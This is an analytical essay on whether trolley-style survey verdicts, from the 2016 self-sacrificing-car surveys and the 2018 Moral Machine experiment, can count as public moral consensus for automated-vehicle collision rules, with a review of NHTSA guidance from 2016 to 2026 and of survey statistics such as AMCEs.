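# Trolley-style survey verdicts as evidence of public moral consensus in automated-vehicle collision rules

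## What a trolley-style verdict is and what a rule-maker can cite it for

Automated-vehicle collision rules are the laws, regulations and guidelines on how a vehicle driven by an automated driving system (ADS) should behave when a crash is happening or imminent. An ADS is the hardware and software that carry out the whole driving task without a human driver. A small part of these rules concerns the dilemma situation, in which the vehicle will harm someone whatever it does and its behaviour determines who is harmed.

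A trolley-style verdict is a survey respondent's choice of whom a vehicle should harm when the scenario makes harm to someone certain. The respondent learns that a car cannot stop, sees two possible outcomes and picks one. Researchers have run such surveys since the mid-2010s, and the Moral Machine experiment of 2018 alone gathered about 40 million verdicts. Some researchers see in these verdicts the beginnings of a public moral consensus, meaning broad public agreement on what is right. Others reject them as a guide to policy, including Dewitt, Fischhoff and Sahlin in their 2019 letter to *Nature*, *'Moral machine' experiment is no basis for policymaking*.

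### From the tram to the questionnaire

The name goes back to *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, in which Foot (1967) imagined a runaway tram whose driver can only choose between two tracks. Five workmen are on one track and one is on the other, and the tram will kill whoever is in its way. Foot compared the driver with a judge facing rioters who hold five hostages and demand a culprit for a crime. The judge can save the hostages only by framing an innocent man and having him executed. Both cases trade one life for five, but most people would have the driver steer towards the one man and would be appalled by the judge's plan.

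Foot considered whether both reactions could be explained by the doctrine of double effect, which holds that a person may sometimes knowingly cause, as a side effect, a harm that it would be wrong to aim at. She ended up preferring a different explanation, based on the duties involved in each case. The driver has a duty not to injure the five and a duty not to injure the one, and can only do the least injury possible. The judge would have to injure one person to aid others, and the duty to aid is weaker than the duty not to injure.

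Thomson (1985), in *The Trolley Problem*, tested Foot's explanation on further cases. In one, a bystander at a switch can turn a trolley away from five workmen and onto one. A bystander who does nothing lets five die but kills nobody, so by Foot's reasoning the bystander should leave the switch alone, just as a surgeon should not cut up one healthy patient to supply organs to five others. Thomson thought the bystander may still turn the trolley. She gave the name "trolley problem" to the puzzle of why the bystander may act and the surgeon may not.

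Philosophers who work this way appeal to what people think. Thomson reported that everybody she had asked would permit the driver to turn. But philosophers used the shared answer as a starting point for finding out which principles fit all the answers at once. In the essay collection *The Trolley Problem*, Lillehammer says the puzzle comes from comparing two cases that involve the same harms but draw different judgments. Thomson later changed her mind and denied that the bystander may turn the trolley, so even the verdict that had set up the problem was open to revision. Ladd (2021), in *Voitures autonomes, dilemmes moraux et éclipse du politique*, argues that Foot's tram case is not strictly a moral dilemma, and that experimental philosophers and the general press have neglected the question of ethical coherence behind it.

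The tram became a car in the work of Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015), in *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, which *Science* published the following year. They paid United States residents 25 cents each to answer questions online. Such respondents form a convenience sample: they chose to take part, and nobody selected them to represent a population. One of the scenarios, which *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) adapts for a test of language models, runs roughly like this:

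> You and a relative are crossing a bridge by car, within the speed limit, when 20 pedestrians appear in front of you. The car's makers could program it to swerve into a barrier and fall into the river, which would kill the two of you and leave the pedestrians unhurt. Or they could program it to hold its course, which would kill all 20 and leave the two of you unhurt. Which is more moral?

Respondents also give a rating between 0 (protect the passenger at all costs) and 100 (save as many lives as possible), and say how likely they would be to buy a car that would stay on course.

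The judge and the surgeon dropped out in the move, and with them the comparison that had given the tram case its point. This matters because people's answers can reverse between cases with the same number of lives at stake. In *Empathy for others' suffering and its mediators in mental health professionals*, 929 participants would flip a switch in a trolley dilemma and 106 would not, but when the dilemma required them to push a man, 158 would do it and 877 would not. The switch case alone would suggest that the public wants to save the greater number, and the pushing case alone would suggest the reverse. Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair (2024), in *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences*, regard the contrast between paired cases as arguably the best defence of unrealistic scenarios, and think that car surveys could adopt it with minor design changes.

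The surveys also dropped Thomson's distinction between "may" and "must". Everybody she asked said that the driver may turn, but only some said that morality requires it. A forced choice, which offers two outcomes and no way to refuse, abstain or treat people equally, records those who think turning is permitted and those who think it is required as the same vote. The surveys left out uncertainty too, by fixing every death in advance. Foot had remarked that in real life the man on the track might find a foothold and survive.

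### Binding rules and advisory documents

Texts on collision behaviour differ in legal force. A binding rule is a statute, regulation or technical requirement that someone must obey. A manufacturer that does not meet one may be refused type-approval, the official certification that a vehicle type meets the legal requirements for sale or use. An advisory document is a report, opinion or guideline that recommends conduct but is not legally binding. Ethics commissions and expert groups usually write documents of this kind.

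A survey is more likely to be cited in an advisory document, which gives reasons and has room for footnotes, than in a binding rule. Binding rules mostly state requirements, and their drafters leave the reasons to preambles, explanatory notes and parliamentary papers. A survey's appearance in an expert report does not prove that it influenced the law, because the legislature may not adopt the report's conclusion, or may adopt it on constitutional grounds unrelated to the survey.

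Claims of influence tend not to make these distinctions. According to *The Science Fiction Science Method* (2025), experiments on car dilemmas have informed specific policy recommendations and subsequent legislation. "Informed" could describe a statute whose drafters copied a survey's majority verdict into law or one whose drafters borrowed an example for the introduction. The only way to tell which happened is to read the sentence in which the survey appears.

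### Four uses of a survey in a policy text

A rule-maker can cite a survey for four purposes. The sentence after each is invented.

- **To define or illustrate a dilemma.** "By a dilemma we mean a case like those in the online surveys, where a car will hit one of two groups."
- **To show public concern or acceptance.** "Six in ten drivers would refuse to ride in a car that might sacrifice them, so the ministry should explain its safety rules before sales begin."
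- **To show what the public holds to be right.** "People in this country believe that a car should save the greater number."
- **To judge an existing rule.** "The ban on weighing age deserves review, because most respondents would spare a child before a pensioner."

A rule-maker who cites a survey only as an illustration doesn't rely on its results, so a survey of ten students would serve as well as one of ten million. Citing it to show public concern requires a decent sample, since the claim fails if only enthusiasts answered. The respondents don't have to be right, because a ministry can take a fear seriously while thinking it mistaken. A claim about what the public holds to be right also depends heavily on how the question was worded and which answers it left out. Using the survey to judge a rule requires all of this and a reason why the public's belief should count against the rule.

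A single paper can shift from one use of survey verdicts to another. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) begin *The Moral Machine experiment* with public acceptance, arguing that ethicists' work would be useless if citizens disagreed with their solutions and stayed away from the vehicles. A few pages later they measure German ethical guidelines against their respondents' answers, though they add that policymakers need not follow public opinion.

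### Three things "consensus" can mean

President Barack Obama raised the car dilemma in a 2016 interview and asked "what are the values that we're going to embed in the cars?", according to the Washington Examiner's *Obama geeks out over artificial intelligence*. Awad and colleagues say he stressed that consensus would be important. "Consensus" can describe three different states of opinion.

Consensus can mean a large majority. In the first study by Bonnefon and colleagues, 76% of 182 participants thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. Whether 76% is enough is a matter of convention, so a rule-maker who uses the word this way should state the threshold.

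It can also mean an average preference, and this is where large samples mislead most easily. Suppose that a million people say whether a car should spare group A or group B, and 600,000 choose A. They spare group A 20 percentage points more often than group B, and the statistical margin on the 60% is about a tenth of a point either way. But 400,000 people still think that the car should do the opposite. A larger sample would measure this split more precisely but wouldn't reduce the disagreement. The average also doesn't show how many people hold a firm view. The same figures would result if 200,000 people insisted on A and the other 800,000 had no view and answered at random.

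Surveys that vary many attributes at once usually report the average marginal component effect (AMCE), which is the average change in a character's chance of survival when the researchers alter one attribute, such as age, and let the others vary. An AMCE can favor one side even when most respondents prefer the other. For example, 100 respondents might compare pairs of groups, where each group is randomly assigned one to five members and is randomly either young or old.

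Forty of the respondents look only at age and always spare the young. In their hands a young group survives 75% of its pairings (all of those against an old group and half of those against another young one) and an old group survives 25%, a gap of 50 points. The other sixty spare the larger group and consult age only when the numbers are equal, in which case they spare the old. Numbers are equal in one pairing out of five, so their gap is a fifth of the size and runs the other way, 10 points in favour of the old. The AMCE for youth is then

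0.4 × 50 − 0.6 × 10 = +14 points,

although sixty respondents in a hundred would spare the old if nothing else differed.

Abramson, Kocak and Magazinnik (2022), in *What Do We Learn about Voter Preferences from Conjoint Experiments?*, established the general result for surveys about election candidates. Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues (2022), in *Using Conjoint Experiments to Analyze Election Outcomes*, accept that result but defend the measure. They argue that because an AMCE combines the direction of preferences with their intensity, it gives an attribute's effect on a candidate's expected vote share, which is what most election researchers want to know. But they also hold that surveys of the usual size cannot recover the fraction of people who prefer an attribute. This limit matters most to a rule-maker, because a claim about what "most people believe" is a claim about that fraction.

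Some recent studies test for consent instead of taking an average, but the threshold for consent can still be low. One test in *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026), which uses the Moral Machine data, treats each country as a single voter with 24 moral weights. A country approves a policy if the two agree on more than half of the dilemmas on which the country has a strong preference. It could therefore approve a policy that goes against its preference in nearly half of those dilemmas. The weights also don't show disagreement among the country's own citizens.

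The third meaning is agreement that survives discussion. In *Fickle Judgments in Moral Dilemmas*, 52.9% of participants judging by intuition gave the utilitarian answer to a trolley dilemma, the one that does least harm overall. The share fell to 43.7% after they deliberated and to 37.0% after they talked in groups, so a narrow majority for that answer became a clear majority against it. In *Adolescents Are More Utilitarian Than Adults in Group Moral Decision‐Making*, 21.5% of adults and 6.4% of adolescents chose to act when alone but then agreed in a group not to act.

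The experiments did not use car scenarios, and a group can sway its members through social pressure as well as good reasons, so the later answer is not necessarily better. Still, the experiments suggest that a quick individual choice is a poor substitute for public deliberation, in which people receive information and discuss a question before giving a view. A 60 to 40 split might become firmer, disappear or reverse after deliberation, and the survey cannot show which.

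### From a majority choice to a justified rule

Writers often move from "most respondents chose X" to "the rule should require X" without comment, but that step needs defending. Faulhaber, Dittmer and colleagues (2017), in *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism*, ran a virtual driving study and found that participants generally spared the highest number of avatars. The second half of their title says the study "provides guidelines for ADVs" (autonomous driving vehicles). The finding describes how people behaved in a simulator, and turning it into a guideline requires some reason why manufacturers should copy them.

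The philosopher John Harris (2019) attacks the step in *The Immoral Machine*. In his reconstruction, the researchers find out what the public would morally prefer, claim that the result has popular acceptance, and then persuade owners and manufacturers that the vehicles have the best solution on board. In a passage that Paulo and colleagues quote, Harris compares this to deciding whether the world is flat by asking people which answer they would like.

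The comparison with the shape of the earth is too quick, because a collision rule is also a political decision about the people who will live under it. Paulo and colleagues make a related point, that democratic lawmaking may well draw on what the public prefers, and that a public morality in which majorities had no say would amount to a "tyranny of the (moral) few". They accept, however, that if 70% of a population is elderly and votes that cars should save the old, the size of the majority does not settle the matter, and that in a constitutional democracy no majority preference may override fundamental rights.

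A rule-maker who wants to base a requirement on a survey therefore has to establish several further premises. The respondents have to resemble the people whom the rule will govern. Their choices have to express a moral belief, not just a preference for the less bad of two outcomes on a screen. That belief has to carry over from scenarios with certain deaths to real traffic, where an ADS works with probabilities. It also has to be a belief about what the law should compel, rather than about what would be right. Respondents distinguish the two. When Bonnefon and colleagues asked about sacrificing a car's occupant to save pedestrians, participants rated the act as highly moral, but their average agreement with a law to enforce it stayed below the midpoint of the scale in every scenario.

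## The 2016 surveys on self-sacrificing cars and the United States federal policy

In six online surveys run between June and November 2015, Bonnefon and colleagues found the split between approving a sacrifice and wanting a law to require it. *Science* published the results in June 2016, and Science in the Classroom's *Driving on autopilot* reprints the article with notes for students. In September 2016, the US Department of Transportation issued a federal policy on automated vehicles that included a short item on ethics. The policy is therefore an early test of whether a rule-maker would use trolley-style verdicts.

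### Who answered, and what they approved

The six samples ranged from 182 to 451 people and totaled 1,928. The respondents were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and the researchers acknowledged that such workers do not necessarily represent the American population. Men and younger people were consistently more enthusiastic about self-driving cars, so the researchers adjusted their analyses for age and sex. They ended each survey with an easy check question, such as how many pedestrians were on the road, and excluded anyone who failed it, typically about 10% of the sample.

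The 76% majority for sacrificing one passenger came from the first and smallest survey, with a 95% confidence interval of 69% to 82%. On the 0-to-100 scale, where 100 meant saving as many lives as possible, the same people gave a median answer of 85. Fewer of them (67%) expected real cars to behave this way, with a median rating of 70. If anything, then, respondents expected cars to sacrifice their passengers too rarely, not too often.

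In the second survey, 451 people considered dilemmas in which the car could save from one to 100 pedestrians. When it could save only one, an average of 23% approved of sacrificing the passenger. Approval rose with the number of pedestrians saved, becoming strong at five or more and reaching about the level found in the first survey. Respondents generally favored sacrificing the passenger only when this would save several others, so it is wrong to summarize the research as showing that people want cars to put pedestrians first.

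### What they would buy

The third survey asked 259 people to imagine themselves in the car alone, with a co-worker or with a family member. Having a relative on board lowered the moral rating of the sacrifice, but the average stayed above the midpoint of the scale, with a confidence interval of 54 to 66. Respondents then rated how likely they would be to buy two kinds of car. The median rating was 50 out of 100 for a car that would protect its passengers even if 10 or 20 pedestrians died, and 19 for one that would minimise casualties and so kill the respondent and the relative.

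A median of 19 means that at least half of the respondents put their own likelihood of buying the car at 19 or lower, not that 19% of them would buy it. The article does not report what percentage would.

The fourth survey asked 267 people to divide 100 points among different programs three times, according to how moral each program was, how comfortable they would be with it in other people's cars, and how likely they would be to buy it. A car that would kill its own passenger to save ten people got a median of 50 points for morality and 50 for use by others, but 33 for purchase. A car that would swerve into one pedestrian to save ten scored well on all three measures. Respondents were therefore open to owning a car that sacrifices one person for ten, but objected when they would be the person sacrificed.

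### What they would let the law require

In the fifth survey, 376 people read about either a human driver who could sacrifice themselves or an algorithm that could sacrifice its car's occupant to save one or ten pedestrians. They rated the sacrifice as equally moral in both cases, with a median of 70. They were more willing to have the law require it of algorithms than of human drivers. Agreement was highest for an algorithm saving ten people, but even then the confidence interval for average agreement was only 33 to 46.

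In the sixth survey, the same 393 people answered the moral, legal and purchase questions while imagining themselves riding alone, with a family member or with their own child. They again rated the sacrifice as moral. Support for government enforcement was highest when respondents imagined only themselves dying to save ten pedestrians, but even then the confidence interval for average support was 36 to 48. The median likelihood of buying a self-driving car was 59 without such regulation and 21 with it.

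Bonnefon and colleagues concluded that most people "seem to disapprove" of a regulation requiring cars to minimise casualties, but the average ratings do not establish that a majority disapproved. If 60 of 100 respondents rated the regulation at 60 and the other 40 rated it at 10, the average would be 40 even though a majority leaned in favour. The figures show only that the regulation had low support on average, and much lower support than the act it would require.

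### Why approval is not a mandate

Respondents in the fifth and sixth surveys, who were similar to those in the first, gave low ratings to a legal requirement that cars sacrifice passengers to save a larger number of pedestrians. A ministry that read only the first survey might miss this and draft a law requiring cars to sacrifice one passenger for ten pedestrians.

Holding both views is consistent. Many people admire a stranger who donates a kidney and would be horrified by a law requiring people to donate one. A legislator cannot learn whether respondents think the same way about cars from a survey that covers only which act is more moral.

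Bonnefon and colleagues explain the gap differently, as a social dilemma. They think people tend to agree that everyone would be better off if all cars minimised casualties, but each person is tempted to ride in a car that protects its passengers and leave the sacrifices to others. Governments often solve such problems by regulating, and Bonnefon and colleagues compare the case to environmental rules and to requiring vaccinations before children start school.

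The researchers doubt that the same remedy would work here. If the regulation put buyers off, it would delay a technology that might eliminate up to 90% of accidents, and the delay could cause more deaths than the regulation prevented. Suppose, for illustration, that human drivers kill 1,000 people a year, that automated cars would kill 100, and that a rule on dilemma situations would reduce this to 95. If the rule delayed the switch by a year, 900 more people would die that year, and the rule would take 180 years to prevent as many deaths.

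This argument uses the survey as evidence of public acceptance, and it is no stronger than its prediction of delay. That prediction is based on ratings people gave in 2015 to a product they could not buy, just after reading a scenario in which they died riding in it. The researchers warned that the gap reflected public feeling "at the very beginning of a new public issue" and might not persist.

The account also does not easily explain the low support for regulation. In an ordinary social dilemma, people who would not sacrifice alone should support a rule that binds everyone, because it ends free-riding and leaves them better off. The respondents may have been reluctant because they doubted that they would gain, distrusted the government, or disliked forcing anyone to die for others. The last possibility fits the finding that they were even less willing to bind human drivers than algorithms,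 but the surveys included no question about their reasons.

Wording may also have affected the answers. In *What might matter in autonomous cars adoption*, Zackova and Romportl (2018) randomly gave 430 Czechs one of two versions of a car dilemma. One version placed the respondent in the car, and the other described a plebiscite on how all such cars should behave. They found the plebiscite version less biased and recommended it for public consultations. Their respondents were mostly young and unusually well educated, but the comparison is relevant to legislators, whose question is closer to the plebiscite's than to the passenger's. With the 2016 results in mind, they also cautioned against drawing early conclusions from public surveys.

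### The seat-belt example

Some philosophers deny that the public faces any such dilemma. Furey and Hill (2020), in *MIT's moral machine project is a psychological roadblock to self-driving cars*, aim mainly at the later Moral Machine experiment, but they take their statement of the dilemma from the 2016 article. They argue that people do not simply value saving the most lives, and only appear to because the surveys leave out the cases that would show otherwise. One of their cases, inspired by the philosopher Patrick Lin, goes roughly like this:

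> An automated car cannot stop. If it holds its course, it will crash into a vehicle whose passenger is not wearing a seat belt. If it swerves, it will crash into a vehicle whose passenger is wearing one.

A car programmed to minimise deaths would swerve into the passenger who had taken care to wear a belt, because that passenger is more likely to survive. Furey and Hill think this seems immoral, because it matters whether a way of acting discourages recklessness. They add a case in which you could save five strangers by diverting a trolley towards your own four children, and say most people agree that you may refuse. They conclude that moral programming has to consider how lives are saved, whose lives they are and whether the program encourages recklessness, and that people would be willing to buy a car programmed this way. They admit they know of no simple rule to replace "save the most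 lives" and recommend an "ugly disjunctive rule", meaning one with many separate conditions.

The seat-belt case weakens one reading of the 2016 results. The scale in the first survey let respondents weigh only the passenger's life and the number of deaths, so someone who would be appalled to see the careful passenger hit could still have answered 85. Bonnefon and colleagues knew there were harder cases. They asked whether a car may avoid a motorcycle by swerving into a wall because its own passenger is more likely to survive than the rider.

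The example is weaker evidence that the gap between what people judge moral and what they would buy is an illusion. Furey and Hill offer no evidence about what people would buy, and respondents in the third survey rated the sacrifice as moral even with a relative in the car. The four-children case shows at most that a parent is morally allowed to refuse to sacrifice them. A person can believe that and still think the sacrifice would be the better act, which would explain why respondents praised the self-sacrificing car but declined to buy it and did not want the law to require it.

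### The federal policy of September 2016

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), part of the Department of Transportation, sets federal safety standards for vehicles. Its *Federal Automated Vehicles Policy* of September 2016 was advisory. It gave manufacturers guidance in fifteen areas, including cybersecurity, crashworthiness and "Ethical Considerations", and provided for them to send NHTSA a safety assessment letter. The department's fact sheet, *DOT AV Policy*, summarized the ethics item as "how vehicles are programmed to address conflict dilemmas on the road".

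In this item, NHTSA observed that software may contain an implicit rule favouring some road users over others, even if nobody intended to program an ethical preference. It therefore asked manufacturers to make such decisions "consciously and intentionally", in cooperation with regulators and other stakeholders, but did not say what they should decide.

The policy's main example is an everyday situation in which a double-parked vehicle blocks the lane and the car can get past only by crossing a double yellow line. Most states forbid this, and it risks a collision with oncoming traffic, so the car's mobility conflicts with both safety and the law. NHTSA then turned to cases where protecting the occupants of one car may endanger the occupants of another. It called this a "dilemma situation" and noted that the programming would strongly influence what happened to each person.

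Because these choices affect people outside the car, NHTSA wanted the solutions to be "broadly acceptable". Manufacturers were to develop their algorithms openly, with input from federal and state regulators, drivers, passengers and vulnerable road users, and to consider the consequences for others.

The item cites no survey. In its single note, NHTSA explains that the discussion is meant only to raise the topic of ethics. The only survey cited in the policy's 123 notes is a federal study of what causes crashes. NHTSA's dilemma also differs from the surveys' standard one, because it sets the occupants of two cars against each other and involves no pedestrians. None of the four uses of a survey in a policy text occurs here.

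The item would not have prevented a manufacturer from running a survey to find out what was "broadly acceptable", but the 2016 results suggest that the survey would have been of little use. Respondents found the casualty-minimising car moral but would not buy it, and they were only lukewarm about buying the car that protected its passengers. "Broadly acceptable" is also a lower standard than a public moral consensus, because people can accept a rule they would not have chosen. And "input" suggests a discussion in which a cyclists' group could reject the options offered and propose others, which a forced-choice survey does not allow.

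### The 2017 guidance drops the item

NHTSA asked for public comments on the policy. According to its Federal Register notice *Automated Driving Systems* (2017), the agency received 160 comments from car makers, technology firms, public agencies, interest groups and private citizens, and also held public meetings. It described the comments as the basis for its next guidance. This was traditional public input, from people interested enough to write in or attend.

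NHTSA's *Automated Driving Systems 2.0* replaced the 2016 policy in September 2017. It reduced the fifteen areas to twelve "safety design elements" and stressed that the guidance was entirely voluntary, with no means of enforcement. According to an NHTSA filing, the agency removed ethical considerations, privacy, and registration and certification. The Future of Privacy Forum's *First Take* pointed out that companies were no longer expected to cover these topics in their assessments. Ethics remained in an endnote, which calls it an important matter for companies to "deliberate" and refers readers to a website.

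The filing gives no reason for the removal. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *NHTSA Releases Improved Federal Automated Driving System Guidance* welcomed the removal and attributed it to a lack of consensus on the right ethical framework for automated driving. This was an advocacy group's explanation, and NHTSA may have had other reasons. The 2016 policy had asked manufacturers to work towards a broadly acceptable answer because people's interests conflict, whereas the institute treated the lack of agreement as a reason to leave the subject out.

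In its 2017 guidance, NHTSA said that the twelve elements represented "the consensus across the industry" on which aspects of design mattered most. This is agreement among companies about engineering priorities, and none of the document's 35 endnotes cites a survey of what the public thinks is right.

### Federal and state rules in 2026

In 2025, NHTSA's *Supporting Statements Part A VSSA* still included the list of twelve elements in a request to continue collecting companies' voluntary self-assessments. Binding federal law has developed slowly and with a different focus. The Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises Congress, reported in March that the federal safety standards were still designed mainly around human drivers and that NHTSA had completed only one rule on automated-vehicle technologies. A 2022 final rule amended 13 standards, chiefly on how well a vehicle limits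 the damage in a crash, according to Sidley's *NHTSA Proposes Amending Federal Crash Avoidance Standards for Autonomous Vehicles*. Such standards cover matters like seat belts and airbags, not whom an ADS should hit or spare.

The 2026 proposals also concern equipment and permissions. The National Law Review's *NHTSA's Commitment to a Federal AV Standard* (2026) reports that in April NHTSA proposed changes to a standard on tyres and load information. Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a proposal to adapt the brake standard to cars without pedals, and the withdrawal of a planned voluntary programme for evaluating automated vehicles. NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) covers exemptions for commercial deployment. None of these proposals addresses the question that manufacturers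 were asked in the 2016 policy.

The Congressional Research Service found that states had taken varied approaches with limited guidance from NHTSA, so confirming that no state regulates the choice between victims would require checking each state's code. NHTSA's 2017 advice to state highway officials covered practical matters such as test permits, registration, police training, liability and insurance.

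A state that wanted such a rule might be able to adopt one. Under the federal statute that NHTSA quoted in its 2016 policy, a state standard must match the federal standard where one exists for the same aspect of a vehicle's performance, and no federal standard covers this aspect. States may have less freedom in future. In a letter quoted by the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy called for new federal standards for driverless vehicles and for a voluntary pilot programme that would override state laws.

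## The Moral Machine experiment of 2018

Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan followed their surveys on self-sacrificing cars with a much larger project. On 23 June 2016, the same month *Science* published the surveys, their team opened the Moral Machine, a website where anyone could decide whom a self-driving car should kill. By 20 December 2017, 2.3 million people in 233 countries, dependencies or territories had made 39.61 million decisions there. Awad and colleagues published the results in *Nature* in November 2018.

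The researchers needed so many answers because the Moral Machine varied nine features and they also wanted to compare countries. Earlier surveys had varied one or two features at a time, such as the number of pedestrians a swerve would save.

### A game with 26 million dilemmas

In every dilemma, a self-driving car's brakes have failed, and it will kill one group if it stays on course or another if it swerves. In the article's example, staying on course kills two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing against the signal. Swerving kills the man, woman and boy in the car. The user sees a drawing of each outcome under the question "What should the self-driving car do?" and has to pick one.

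Each group has one to five members, drawn from a cast of 20 characters that includes a baby in a stroller, a pregnant woman, a doctor, an athlete, a homeless person, a criminal, a dog and a cat. A session consists of 13 dilemmas. Two dilemmas test each of six attributes: whether the characters are humans or pets, how many there are, and their age, gender, fitness and social status. The thirteenth is entirely random. In every dilemma, the software also varies which group dies if the car does nothing, whether one group is riding in the car, and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally. Leaving aside the random dilemmas, these rules allow about 26 million combinations.

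At the end of a session, the site showed users which character they had spared most and which they had sacrificed most, compared their priorities with the average user's, and let them share the summary on social media. From October 2016, it also invited them to answer questions about themselves. Awad and colleagues used the answers of 492,921 people to study individual differences.

The researchers describe the users' task in three ways. The site asked what the car "should" do. In the article, users click on the outcome they "find preferable", and in the supplement by Awad and colleagues they choose the one they consider "most acceptable". A rule-maker who cites these verdicts as moral beliefs relies on the strongest of these three readings.

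### What the nine averages say

For each attribute, the researchers calculated an AMCE, which here is the probability that users spared a group with one version of the attribute minus the probability that they spared a group with the other. The article shows the nine values in a chart, and Paulo and colleagues list them as numbers. The last two columns of the table below convert each value into shares of decisions.

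| Preference | AMCE | Decisions for the favoured side | Decisions for the other side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans over pets | 0.58 | 79% | 21% |
| More characters over fewer | 0.51 | 75.5% | 24.5% |
| Young over old | 0.49 | 74.5% | 25.5% |
| Lawful over unlawful pedestrians | 0.35 | 67.5% | 32.5% |
| Higher over lower social status | 0.35 | 67.5% | 32.5% |
| Fit over large | 0.16 | 58% | 42% |
| Female over male | 0.12 | 56% | 44% |
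| Pedestrians over passengers | 0.10 | 55% | 45% |
| Staying on course over swerving | 0.06 | 53% | 47% |

The conversion works because the analysis of each attribute always sets one version against the other. In an age dilemma, exactly one of the two groups survives. If *y* is the share of decisions that spare the young and *o* the share that spare the old, then

*y* + *o* = 1 and *y* − *o* = 0.49,

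which gives *y* = 0.745 and *o* = 0.255. About one decision in four therefore went against the young. An AMCE of 0.49 does not mean that 49% of people would spare the young, or that the young survived 49% of the time.

Some of the labels are misleading without the supplement. The age dilemmas also set children against adults and adults against the elderly, so "young" means the younger of two groups. "Higher status" means business executives and "lower status" means homeless people, because the researchers left doctors, pregnant women and criminals out of this calculation. In the dilemmas about numbers, the larger group contained the same characters as the smaller one plus extra characters of any type, including criminals and cats. Users never had to choose between two children and three pensioners in these dilemmas, so the value of 0.51 does not show how many older people they would sacrifice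 for a child.

The ranking of the nine preferences depends partly on how the researchers paired the groups. If half of the age dilemmas had paired two young groups or two old groups, half of the young groups and half of the old groups in those dilemmas would have survived, whatever users thought about age. With users' preferences unchanged, the overall survival rate would be 62.25% for the young and 37.75% for the old, and the AMCE would fall to 0.245.

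Awad and colleagues acknowledge this. They had recently added some dilemmas of this kind but kept them out of the main results. They expected that giving these dilemmas equal weight would halve the values for species, age, gender, fitness and status, leave the value for numbers unchanged and raise the rest. Sparing the lawful would then rank second and sparing the young about fourth. The preference for the young ranks among the three strongest in the article under one particular design. The finding that users spared the young in about three out of four direct choices does not depend on that ranking.

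### The one decision in four

The 25.5% is a share of decisions, not of people. It could come from a quarter of users always sparing the old, or from nearly all users favouring the young but making exceptions. Each session contained only two dilemmas designed to test age, which is too few to show whether one person follows a consistent rule.

A reanalysis of the same data, *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (2019), suggests that exceptions to users' general preferences matter a great deal. In one set of dilemmas with female characters, users spared the young 87% of the time when the young were crossing legally and 53% when they were crossing illegally. In another set, the share fell from 94% to 72%. A ministry that read only the average across legal and illegal crossings might conclude that the public wants cars to protect the young, even though users were almost evenly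 divided in some situations.

The researchers also ranked the characters by comparing how often users spared each one with how often they spared an ordinary adult. Users spared the baby, the girl, the boy and the pregnant woman most often. At the bottom of the ranking, they spared the criminal less often than the dog. Few people would defend a law based on that result, and Awad and colleagues say in a footnote that they do not endorse valuing some humans above others or suggest that vehicles should discriminate in this way. The ranking is still a useful warning, because the results about the criminal and about children came from the same clicks.

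### Three clusters of countries

Awad and colleagues compared the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents by calculating the nine AMCEs for each. They put the values on a common scale, started with each country as its own cluster, and repeatedly merged the most similar clusters. The resulting tree had three large groups at the top.

The Western cluster contains North America and many European countries. The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. The Southern cluster contains Latin American countries, France and some territories with French ties. The clusters do not match the jurisdictions that regulate vehicles. Germany is in the Western cluster and France is in the Southern, although the European Union approves vehicle types under common rules.

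The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern, and the preference for sparing people of higher status followed the same pattern. Southern countries also had a weaker preference for humans over pets and stronger preferences for women and for fit characters. Western countries had a stronger preference for letting the car stay on course. All three clusters gave similar weight to sparing pedestrians over passengers and to sparing people who obeyed the law.

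These differences are in strength, though the common scale can make them look like differences in direction. Ng and Kasneci (2026), in *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients*, re-examined the country data and found that all 130 countries favoured the larger group, the young and those of higher status. Japan had the weakest preference for the larger group, which the Moral Machine's online map shows as 0.00 because it sets the weakest country at zero and the strongest at one. Japan's actual AMCE was 0.374, so Japanese users spared the larger group in about 69% of direct choices.

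The clusters resemble older cultural maps, which Awad and colleagues treat as evidence that the data are reliable. When they divided the countries into nine clusters and matched each with one of nine groups on an established cultural map, 54% of countries fell into matching pairs, far more than with random groupings. The more a country differed culturally from the United States, the more its users' choices differed from those of Americans, with a correlation of 0.49. Users in individualistic countries had stronger preferences for saving more lives and saving the young. For each standard deviation increase in a country's rule-of-law score, the preference for saving lawful pedestrians was 3.4 percentage points higher.

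Patterns like these would be unlikely if users had clicked at random, but they do not show that a country's users resemble its population. Young graduates in Tokyo and Toronto might differ from each other in the same way as their countries' populations do. One of the correlations may even result from who visited the site. Users in countries with high income inequality were more inclined to spare executives over homeless people. Awad and colleagues suggest in the article that people there may have absorbed inequality into their moral views, but they add in the supplement that the cause may be an excess of high-status users in those countries. If so, wealthier users favoured people like themselves, which is a poor reason to program a car to do the same.

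### Who took part

The Moral Machine had a very large convenience sample. Among participants who answered the questions about themselves, about 70% were men, and most had been to college and were in their twenties or thirties. One country supplied 448,125 participants, about a fifth of the total, while the country with the fewest of the 130 supplied 101. The researchers gave both countries equal weight when they grouped countries into clusters.

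At the average number of decisions per user, 101 people would have answered about 270 dilemmas designed to test age. Even if they were a random sample, the country's AMCE for age would have a margin of error of roughly ten percentage points either way. The 40 million decisions make the worldwide average extremely precise, but they don't make a small country's figure any more precise.

Awad and colleagues defend the sample as close to the internet-connected, technically minded people who are most interested in driverless cars and likely to buy them first. This defense is stronger for predicting whether early customers will accept a car than for setting a rule about whom a car may hit, because pedestrians who will never own such a car have at least as much at stake as its buyers.

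The researchers reweighted their American respondents to test how much the sample's makeup affected the results. They sorted the respondents into 300 cells by age, gender, income and education, and compared each cell's share of the sample with its share of the population in a large Census Bureau survey. For example, if women over 60 with a given income and education made up 2% of the population but only 0.5% of the sample, each of their answers would count four times. The researchers dropped the twenty cells with no usable respondents, which together covered less than 4% of the census data.

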